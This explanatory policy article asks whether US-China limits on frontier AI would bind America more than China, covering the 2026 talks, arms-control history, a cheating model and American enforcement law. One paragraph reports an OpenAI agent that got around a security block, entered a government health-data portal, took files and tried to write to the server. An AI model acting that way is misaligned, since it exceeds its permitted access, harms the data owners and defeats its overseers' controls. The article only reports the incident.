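# Would democracies be bound more tightly than China by international limits on AI?

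## What limits on AI have been proposed, and what have the United States and China agreed?

International limits on artificial intelligence are restrictions that two or more states would place on how their companies, laboratories and armed forces build or use AI systems. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and usually begin with the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build most such models. The two governments have no agreement that limits AI development. They have held official talks on AI since 2024, and in the autumn of 2026 they agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The heads of several American AI companies were asking for much more at the time. Critics of a fuller agreement object that courts, journalists and whistleblowers would force the United States to comply,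 while China would face no comparable pressure. The strength of this objection depends partly on the limit, since some limits are far easier to break in secret than others.

### What the limits would restrict

A cap on the size of training runs is the easiest limit to write down. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations that specialised chips perform to train the model. A common rule of thumb puts this at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with one trillion parameters and twenty trillion tokens of data would therefore need about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in three months, so the run would occupy nearly 40,000 such chips for three months.

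Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, the company planning that run would have to shrink the model or train it on less data. A company could try to hide a run above the cap by splitting it between sites, passing it off as ordinary commercial service, or moving much of the computation to a stage that the rule does not count as training. The two sides would also have to lower the cap over time to keep it equally strict, because engineers find better algorithms that get more capability out of the same compute (the computing power that trains or runs a model).

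Other proposals would restrict research methods, especially the use of AI to automate AI research. The concern is that AI systems could propose experiments, write and run the code, and use the results to build their own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Research staff and their managers would have to keep people in charge of whichever steps the rule reserved for them. A laboratory might violate the rule by letting AI agents redesign a training method and start the new run without human review. This would not change the building's appearance or the chips inside, so the evidence would be in logs, internal messages and employees' memories. The rule would also be hard to define, because engineers already use AI to write code and somebody would have to decide how much AI help counts as automation.

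Limits on deployment restrict how a model is released or used once it exists. A rule might forbid companies from releasing a model before certain safety tests, or bar particular uses, such as armed forces letting a system order an attack. Outsiders would know within hours if a company published an untested model for anyone to download, but they might never know if it gave the same model to an intelligence service.

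Rules on conduct after an incident would apply only once something had gone wrong. They would require developers or their governments to notify the other side, stop the system and preserve the records. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster CCTV, describes a recent case. In June an OpenAI agent that was gathering Australian medical data got around a security block, entered a government health-data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. If a rule required notice within, say, three days, investigators would want to know when the company found out and whom it told. A developer or government would break such a rule by failing to report, which is hard to prove unless the incident becomes known some other way.

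### Compliance, verification and breakout

Compliance means conduct that matches the terms of an agreement, whatever the motive. If a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations and a company stops at half that because it has run out of chips, the company complies, even though the treaty didn't cause it to stop. A good record therefore does not prove that a state feels bound. Asymmetric compliance, the outcome that the critics fear, occurs when one party keeps its limits and another breaks them, because their domestic institutions constrain them differently.

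Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. For example, an inspector might visit a data centre, count the chips and compare their usage logs with the operator's declaration. Assessing the evidence may be harder than collecting it, because the logs could show that 40,000 chips ran at full load for three months without showing whether they trained a forbidden model or answered customers' questions.

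A state can check some of another state's compliance without anybody's permission by using national technical means, which are its own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception. An American satellite might photograph new transformers and cooling equipment at a site missing from China's list of declared data centres, and a Chinese satellite can do the same over the United States.

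Breakout is a violation, open or secret, that gains a decisive advantage before the other side can respond. Suppose a state keeps to a cap for two years while it stockpiles chips, and then trains a forbidden model in three months. Its rival takes two months to notice the training, four more to restart its own programme and three to train a matching model. The violator is then the only one with such a model for six months. Whether a six-month lead would be decisive is disputed. The more such a lead matters, the sooner a violation has to be detected, and even a short delay may be too long if the lead is decisive.

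### The calls to slow down, and Beijing's answer

Several of the 2026 proposals came from within the industry and called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Marina Favaro of the Anthropic Institute warned about recursive self-improvement. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026): outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

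In the essay, Amodei described China as an authoritarian country that could abuse AI, but he also urged the United States to try to agree on international limits with it, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider, which cited the *Washington Post*. That weekend, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to work together to restrain the pace of AI development.

By Monday both governments had turned the idea down. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. According to The Insider, China's Foreign Ministry accused the heads of American AI companies of spreading narratives of threat and provoking confrontation and unfair competition. A column in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as a Cold War tactic whose real purpose was to slow Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and shut China out of writing the rules. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security,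 complained in an article that some countries invoke national security to deny others advanced technology, a reference to American export controls on chips. The Insider counts this article as part of the response, but it came out on the same weekend as the essay, so Chen was probably expressing an existing grievance rather than replying to it.

None of this means that China rejects limits in principle. Reuters reported in September that China's cyberspace regulator had just publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", and that a blog affiliated with state media, while attacking Anthropic, insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, and that Zhao Hai, of the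 Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had called at Davos in January for the official dialogue to resume. Such remarks are easy to make and do not bind the government, but they are consistent with Beijing objecting more to who is proposing the limits, and to the chip controls that accompany them, than to the idea of a limit.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, said in late November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. By then, the administration had instead moved towards talks with Beijing about AI risks.

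### What the two governments have agreed

After the San Francisco summit in 2023, the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI. According to CCTV, the delegations first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI.

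On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi came to Washington on a state visit a few days later. The White House gave the US account of the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to its wording on AI, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. CCTV reported the same two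 results and the same November date, but used the older term "artificial intelligence".

In the September agreement, the United States and China promised to talk and to set up a line for emergencies. The White House did not define what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. With a commitment this loose, it would be hard to prove that a government had broken it by keeping quiet about an accident. The American side intended the commitment to be loose; Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

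Accounts differ on whether the channel works yet. CCTV reported in early October that Kevin Rudd, whom it identified as the head of the Asia Society, said he understood it to be running. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that it was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The VOA account deserves more weight because it is later and rests on people briefed on the preparations.

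In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also repeated that the two countries had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Exchanging testing practices would not oblige either country to test its models.

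Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and reports differ on what they agreed about AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. According to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi both thought some limits, at least minimal ones, would be a good thing, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. On 20 November he announced that the two countries would have "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

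Bessent was more specific on television that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* attributes two versions of the understanding to him. In the broad version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the narrow version, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would violate the broad version but quite possibly comply with the narrow one.

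VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained the understanding. The Chinese government's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. The claim that Xi agreed to a military rule therefore rests on Bessent's word. He may well be right, but the understanding was oral and only the American side has described it, in two versions, so it contains little that China could clearly violate. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human participation would be enough.

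A reported incident at sea shows why that last point matters. According to a September CNN report relayed by CCTV, an American patrol prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. At the last moment an officer looked into the report and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Humans were involved at every stage, including when the error was made. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

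The two governments have agreed to little of what has been proposed. The incident channel covers conduct after something has gone wrong, and the Shenzhen understanding, if it holds, covers one military use. Nothing they have agreed to caps training runs, restricts the automation of AI research, delays the release of models or otherwise requires a company in either country to develop AI more slowly. Some analysts favor keeping it that way. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argued in July for a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control-style deal, with export controls excluded from negotiation.

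Export controls have stayed out of the negotiations. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

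## What is the argument that America would be bound and China would not?

Critics of a binding agreement on AI argue that it would slow down America but not China. In the United States, they say, a limit would become law, and companies would obey it because courts could punish violations and journalists and employees could expose them. In China the Communist Party stands above the courts and controls the press, so it could let a favoured laboratory ignore the limit, and nobody inside the country could stop or expose it.

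Suppose both governments cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations and an American company plans a run of twice that size. Its lawyers would object, and if managers overruled them, any of several hundred engineers could go to a regulator, a reporter or a congressional committee. A Chinese company with the same plan might have a minister's approval and an undeclared data centre. Critics say an engineer there who objected would have nowhere safe to complain.

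### The case against signing

The bluntest recent statement of this argument is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). Michaela Dodge is at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They give two reasons why China favours arms control for AI. The first is that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that Chinese leaders know the rule of law stands behind treaties in the United States and allied countries, and so expect Americans to more or less obey whatever their government signs, while party members make sure that Chinese organisations do not. The second is that China is behind in frontier models and the hardware that runs them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

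They see the same pattern in trade, where they say China takes the benefits of agreements and uses state power to block enforcement at home. They also argue that a party that keeps a treaty stops learning about the weapons it restricts, while a cheat goes on learning. In AI, engineers at an American laboratory that kept to a cap for three years would never have trained a larger model, and their counterparts at a secret Chinese site might have three years' practice. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of their section on the current state of AI. The argument about compliance is in the other sections.)

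Keegan McBride, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, put more weight on monitoring. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), they point out that nuclear weapons need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move, which makes it possible to monitor a treaty limiting them. Inspectors of AI systems would probably need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which rivals are very unlikely to grant. They conclude that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

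Their point about access is a stronger objection to rules on what a model may do than to a cap on training, because an inspector can count chips without reading anyone's code. McBride and Thierer reply that the huge resources needed for frontier training are a temporary barrier and that this is "changing rapidly". So far, the resources needed at the frontier have not fallen. Chris McGuire wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, before the Beijing summit of May 2026, that the computing power behind a leading model was growing exponentially.

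The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before that summit, describes two ways a treaty can end up restricting only one side. A party can leave openly and build what it likes while the others are still organised around the old limits, as Japan did with the naval treaties of the interwar years. Or it can stay in and cheat secretly, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. The institute says both happened because compliance was hard to check and countries lost little by defecting, and it thinks AI carries a high risk of both.

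Distrust of Beijing crosses party lines. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, also thinks that an agreement today would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner", while James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks that might lead to an international agreement. A cruder version of the argument appeared in The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* claimed that a pact nobody could verify would slow down "exactly one country: ours".

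### Cold War origins

American conservatives made the same argument about the Soviet Union. In August 1987, when Washington and Moscow were close to an agreement to scrap their intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a paper on how to verify compliance. Dewey observed that the open and adversarial American political system forces Washington to comply, and that Moscow could learn much about American conduct by following the media, public debate and congressional hearings. Washington could not observe Soviet conduct this way. Even when it found a violation, Americans argued about what to do and did not respond quickly.

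Yet Dewey did not advise against signing. He wanted strict verification, including the right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, and he thought a complete ban would be easier to check than a cap. Under a ban, finding any missile would prove a violation, but if a treaty allowed each side 33 missiles, inspectors who found one would have to work out whether it was number 32 or number 34.

*Democracy and Arms Control*, a Cold War essay in the Claremont Review of Books, drew a harsher conclusion from the same record. It argued that twenty years of treaties favouring the Soviets suggested that the "dynamics of democracy" made arms control negotiations a threat to national security.

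*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study of naval and nuclear treaties, gives the fullest account of why a democracy might respond slowly to a violation. To respond, a government that has celebrated a treaty must admit that it is failing, tell voters that they are less safe than promised and ask them to pay for more weapons. The officials who negotiated the treaty have their reputations to protect. Supporters warn that retaliation would destroy what remains of the agreement, and no president can commit the next one to a particular penalty. Dodge quotes Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, who argued in the early 1960s that "detecting violations is not enough" and that whether the violator gains depends on the consequences.

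Dodge makes an equally strong claim about American conduct. She writes that the division of powers, checks and balances and relative openness make it "nearly impossible" for the United States to subvert an agreement deliberately. Even if she is right about cheating, an American government that finds a treaty too burdensome can still withdraw, so the United States is bound only for as long as it chooses to stay in.

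Critics of AI agreements also invoke the strategist Colin Gray, who made a different argument. His *House of Cards* (1992) described an "Arms Control Paradox" in which states with the strongest motives for war against each other have the least interest in limiting their weapons. States can therefore easily reach significant agreements only when they don't need them, so Gray called such agreements "either impossible or unimportant", a phrase he borrowed from the columnist George Will. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), which takes its title from Gray's subtitle, was published by the same think tank as Dodge.

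The paradox does not depend on one side being a democracy and would apply equally to two hostile autocracies. It predicts that rivals will sign nothing important, not that they will sign and only one will comply. It also does little to account for enemies who fear the same accident. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose ideas shaped Cold War arms control, had such enemies in mind. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022), they thought the purpose of arms control was to make war less likely, less violent if it came, and less expensive to prepare for.

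### Five premises

The argument that only America would be bound combines five claims:

- Asymmetry of restraint: domestic law and politics stop the American government from violating an agreement, and do not stop the Chinese government.
- Asymmetry of visibility: violations in an open society come to light more easily than violations in a closed one.
- Asymmetry of response: democracies are slower to act on a rival's proven violation.
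- Intent to cheat: China would sign while planning to break the limit.
- A large prize: a successful violation would bring an advantage big enough to justify the risk and to harm the party that complied.

Either restraint or visibility alone can hold the United States to a limit. An official who could get around the courts might still comply because somebody would leak an order to break the limit, and one who could keep the order secret might comply because the agency's lawyers refused to approve it. Critics can therefore argue that America would be bound even if one of these two premises is wrong.

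The claim that China intends to cheat is the least supported part of the argument. Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese plan or statement showing such intent. They infer it from Beijing's trade record, its political aims and the conduct of Germany and the Soviet Union. Other critics describe Chinese behaviour that does not fit the claim well. McBride and Thierer note that China refused to endorse even a nonbinding blueprint on military AI, and McGuire says it has long refused substantive arms control with the United States. A government that expected to ignore its promises would have less reason to refuse to make them, though it might still refuse in order to keep inspectors out.

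The critics do not need this premise, however. A government may sign in good faith and change its mind two years later, when a secret training run looks cheap and the potential gain looks large. Critics can therefore argue from opportunity and temptation without knowing what Chinese leaders privately intend.

McBride and Thierer also weaken their own case by writing that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is under threat. If this is true of nations in general, it applies to the United States too. The difference between the two countries then depends entirely on whether American institutions are strong enough to stop a government under threat from cheating.

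One-sided compliance is also not always dangerous. If China broke a rule requiring notice of AI accidents within three days, and the United States kept it, Americans would have a legitimate grievance but would have lost little. A secret training run that gave China a decisive advantage would be dangerous. To show that an agreement would leave the United States worse off than no agreement, critics have to show that cheating would bring a large advantage and that it would go unnoticed or unanswered until too late. To show that the United States should reject all binding limits, they would have to show this for every limit, including those that are easy to monitor or bring little gain to a cheat.

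Some of their complaints would apply even if nobody cheated. If a party withdraws lawfully and then races ahead, as in R Street's naval example, the danger comes from the others' slow response. If China is eight months behind, as McGuire estimates, a cap that both countries honoured would let it catch up while American companies waited at the limit. The Dossier's complaint about the Paris climate agreement, that America promised early cuts while China promised to let its emissions peak around 2030, is also about what each side promised. Better inspections would not fix these problems, so negotiators would have to change the terms.

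### What the critics would do instead

The critics largely agree on the problem but recommend different responses. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny its adversaries access to the technology, support American and allied industry, and go as fast as possible. McBride and Thierer call dialogue on AI safety wise but binding constraints foolish. The R Street Institute would accept voluntary norms and crisis channels modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It worries mainly that officials seeking a success at a summit will let the talks drift into enforceable limits. MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour cooperation, want something close to the same voluntary measures for now.

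McGuire would hold narrow talks on safety while tightening export controls on chips, cloud access and chipmaking technology, which he thinks could widen the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. In his view, China would then have more reason to want limits on American AI, and would be far more likely to keep its side of an agreement because it would fear detection and retaliation. This is a significant concession, because it means his claim that an agreement is impossible to verify applies to present conditions, which he expects American pressure to change.

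Some of Dodge's own remedies address the slow response. She would assign every negotiation a "red team" to challenge the negotiators' assumptions. Before approving a treaty, Congress would demand a list of the most likely violations and make the administration name a concrete consequence for each. The government would also keep the industrial capacity to respond in time. She remains deeply sceptical of arms control, and says the United States would be better off with none at all without such reforms. But if reforms can speed up the response, the asymmetry of response is at least partly a matter of American policy and not a fixed property of democracy.

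Even if China would comply less than the United States, that alone does not justify developing AI as fast as possible. Someone can believe that China would cheat and still think that an unrestrained race is more dangerous than a flawed agreement, or that the United States should regulate its own companies whatever China does. The signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter fear the technology itself, and proving that an agreement would bind the two countries unequally would not address that fear.

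### A small model of cheating

A simple model can show how the premises interact. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Let G be what a state gains by cheating if nobody finds out, S the penalty it suffers if somebody does, and p the chance of detection. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × S

which is positive, so that cheating pays, whenever p is below G/(G + S).

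With a prize of G = 10 and a penalty of S = 5, the threshold is 10/15, or 0.67, so the other side would need to catch two in three violations to deter cheating. If the penalty rises to 30, the threshold falls to 10/40, or 0.25, and catching one in four is enough. If the prize then rises to 100, the threshold climbs to 100/130, or 0.77. Critics who think a lead in AI would be decisive are in effect assuming that G is enormous, and therefore that ordinary monitoring and penalties would not deter cheating.

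The chance of detection, p, is higher for the United States because it is easier to observe than China. Suppose that G is still 10 and S is still 5, and that p is 0.9 for an American violation and 0.3 for a Chinese one. Cheating is then worth −3.5 to the United States and +5.5 to China, so only the United States has a reason to comply, even though both countries face the same limit, prize and penalty.

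The honest party faces a different calculation. Suppose that the United States always complies. Compared with having no agreement, it gains 10 if China complies too, loses 40 if China cheats undetected, and loses 5 if it detects the cheating. With q as the chance that China cheats, signing is worth

(1 − q) × 10 − q × [(1 − p) × 40 + p × 5]

At p = 0.8, the expected loss when China cheats is 8 + 4 = 12. Signing is worthwhile if 10(1 − q) is greater than 12q, which means q, the chance that China cheats, must be below about 45% (10/22). At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 28 + 1.5 = 29.5, and signing is worthwhile only if q is below about 25%. The United States can therefore gain from signing without trusting China completely, but it needs considerably more trust when detection is poor.

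Changing the losses matters as much as changing the chance of detection:

| Case | Chance of detection | Loss if undetected | Loss if detected | Signing pays if the chance of cheating is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection | 0.8 | 40 | 5 | 45% |
| Poor detection | 0.3 | 40 | 5 | 25% |
| Good detection, slow response | 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 29% |
| Poor detection, smaller loss | 0.3 | 15 | 5 | 45% |

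If the response is slow, the United States loses 20 instead of 5 even when it detects a violation, and most of the benefit of good detection disappears, which is Iklé's point. In the last case, detection is still poor, but the United States loses only 15 from undetected cheating, perhaps because the agreement let it keep chips and trained staff ready to catch up. Signing is then as good a choice as it was when the probability of detection was 0.8.

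The chance that China cheats also depends on the first calculation. If the chance of detection is 0.3 and the penalty is 5, China does better by cheating, so the United States should expect cheating and refuse to sign. If the penalty is 30, China does better by complying, even with the same chance of detection, and q may well fall below 25%. Beijing's decision depends on its own estimates of p, G and S. A leadership that overrates its secrecy, or believes that the Americans are already cheating, may break a limit that it would have done better to keep. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were honouring.

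Each reply to the critics changes a different part of this calculation. Better intelligence raises p. Leverage, the ability to harm another state or withhold benefits from it, raises S. The design of an agreement can reduce G, for example by capping something that gives little advantage to a side that secretly exceeds the cap for a few months. It can also reduce the honest party's losses by letting that party resume work as soon as it finds a violation.

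## How tightly would courts, the press and whistleblowers bind the United States?

An AI limit would bind American companies tightly if Congress wrote it into a statute. Prosecutors could enforce it, and employees who reported violations to the government would have some legal protection. It would bind a classified government programme much more loosely, because hardly anyone can sue over a programme they cannot prove exists, and staff who describe one to a reporter risk prison. A president can also leave most international agreements without Congress's approval.

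### From signature to law

In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved and the president has ratified. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president makes it without that vote, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or his own constitutional powers. A political commitment has no legal force, though breaking one can have serious consequences. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for Congress, cites estimates that more than 90 per cent of American international agreements are executive agreements.

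A 1961 law generally stops the government from promising significant limits on American forces or armaments except through a treaty or a statute. That law would probably cover a cap on military AI but might not cover one on training a commercial chatbot, so a president could try to agree to the latter alone. A treaty would be hard to get through the Senate. Democrats will hold it by 56 seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so even with every Democrat in favour, a treaty would need eleven Republican votes.

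The agreements the United States and China reached in the autumn of 2026 appear to be non-binding political commitments. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding deals to Congress every month, and to put oral agreements in writing so it can report them. But Mulligan notes that Congress exempted deals made under military or intelligence authorities. That exemption might cover the oral Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

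American courts may be unable to enforce even a treaty that the Senate has approved. American authorities failed to tell 51 arrested Mexicans, including José Medellín, that they had a right to contact their consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that this violated the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, and that American courts had to review the 51 convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

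In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas. The majority accepted that the United States had an international obligation, but held that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it or if the treaty is "self-executing", meaning that its terms show an intention for it to take effect as law on ratification. Under the United Nations Charter, each member state undertakes to comply with the International Court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise of future action by the political branches, and held that the president could not turn it into domestic law on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case*.

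Suppose each party to an AI treaty "undertakes to ensure" that no training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations. An American judge would probably read that as a promise that Congress would pass a law. Until it did, a company could train at twice the cap without breaking domestic law. The United States would then be violating the treaty even though nobody in the government had decided to.

Careful drafting could not avoid this problem entirely. Lower courts have held or suggested that no treaty can spend public money or create a crime by itself, so an AI agreement that relied on inspectors and criminal penalties would still need legislation from Congress. Whether Congress would act is uncertain. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes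 the scope and timing of any law hard to predict.

The ban on chemical weapons shows how treaty limits become domestic law when Congress does act. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing law about eighteen months later. Prosecutors used that law against a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. The case shows that prosecutors may try to apply an implementing law even to private disputes, and that judges may read it narrowly.

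### Who could go to court

If Congress did turn a cap into law, the government could stop a company quickly. In June 2026 it used existing powers to impose export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The Commerce Department fully lifted the controls by the end of the month. The executive branch can therefore restrain American companies easily when it wants to, and it can change its mind within weeks.

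It is less clear who could act if the executive branch chose not to enforce the limits. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A rival company that lost customers because it obeyed the cap might qualify, but someone who simply feared powerful AI probably would not. Challenging a restriction is often easier than suing to have it enforced, because a restriction usually injures somebody in an obvious way. The company Legion LegalTech, for example, sued the government over the June controls while they were still new.

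China could do little in an American court to hold the United States to a treaty. If a treaty isn't self-executing, it gives nobody a right that judges can enforce. In an 1884 case that Mulligan cites, the Supreme Court said that a treaty depends for its enforcement on "the interest and the honor of the governments which are parties to it".

Suing over a classified programme is harder still. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the National Security Agency was intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not show that interception was "certainly impending". They would have needed information that the government was keeping secret to show this.

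A plaintiff who establishes standing can still lose to the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. Judges sometimes dismiss a whole case because it cannot go forward without that evidence. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, on this ground, even though the government had publicly acknowledged the programme.

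If the NSA trained a model above an agreed cap in a classified data centre, it is hard to think of anyone who could challenge it in court. The agency's own lawyers would decide whether the run was legal, and they could interpret the treaty loosely. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, allowed far more testing than earlier administrations had thought. Senators objected, and Congress refused to pay for tests that depended on the new interpretation. Congress was the effective check, and it could act because the administration had announced its interpretation publicly.

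A presidential memorandum directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the same June roundup by Lau, Frame and Lennett. AI work in these agencies, where courts have the least reach, is therefore likely to grow.

### What employees and Congress can reveal

Current law only partly protects an engineer who exposes an American company for breaking a limit, although critics of AI agreements assume the engineer could do so safely. The main statute is California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

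The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government is protected from retaliation. Only "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

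SB 53 would therefore help most once a cap had become law. If Congress had enacted the cap, any employee in California who reasonably believed their company was exceeding it could report this to the authorities under the state's general whistleblower law. If the cap were only a political commitment, exceeding it would break no law. A data-centre engineer who reported an oversized training run would then be protected only if they were a covered employee and could show reasonable cause to believe that the run created a specific danger of catastrophe, which most oversized runs would not obviously do.

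California's SB 53 protects AI company employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers or authorised investigators, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Journalists are not on that list. The law forbids companies to use contracts or policies to block the reports it protects. But legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, and AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while the large developers that SB 53 covers have revenues above $500 million. The damages a dismissed employee could win in court may deter a company more.

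The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to contractors and to workers in other states. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect current and former workers who reported violations of federal law, failures to respond to specific dangers, or security lapses that could let a foreign power steal AI technology. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

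The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that in June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of leading AI companies said publicly that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation had kept them from raising safety concerns.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* noted in June that an earlier draft included whistleblower protections, so employees would not necessarily be worse off under the federal rules.

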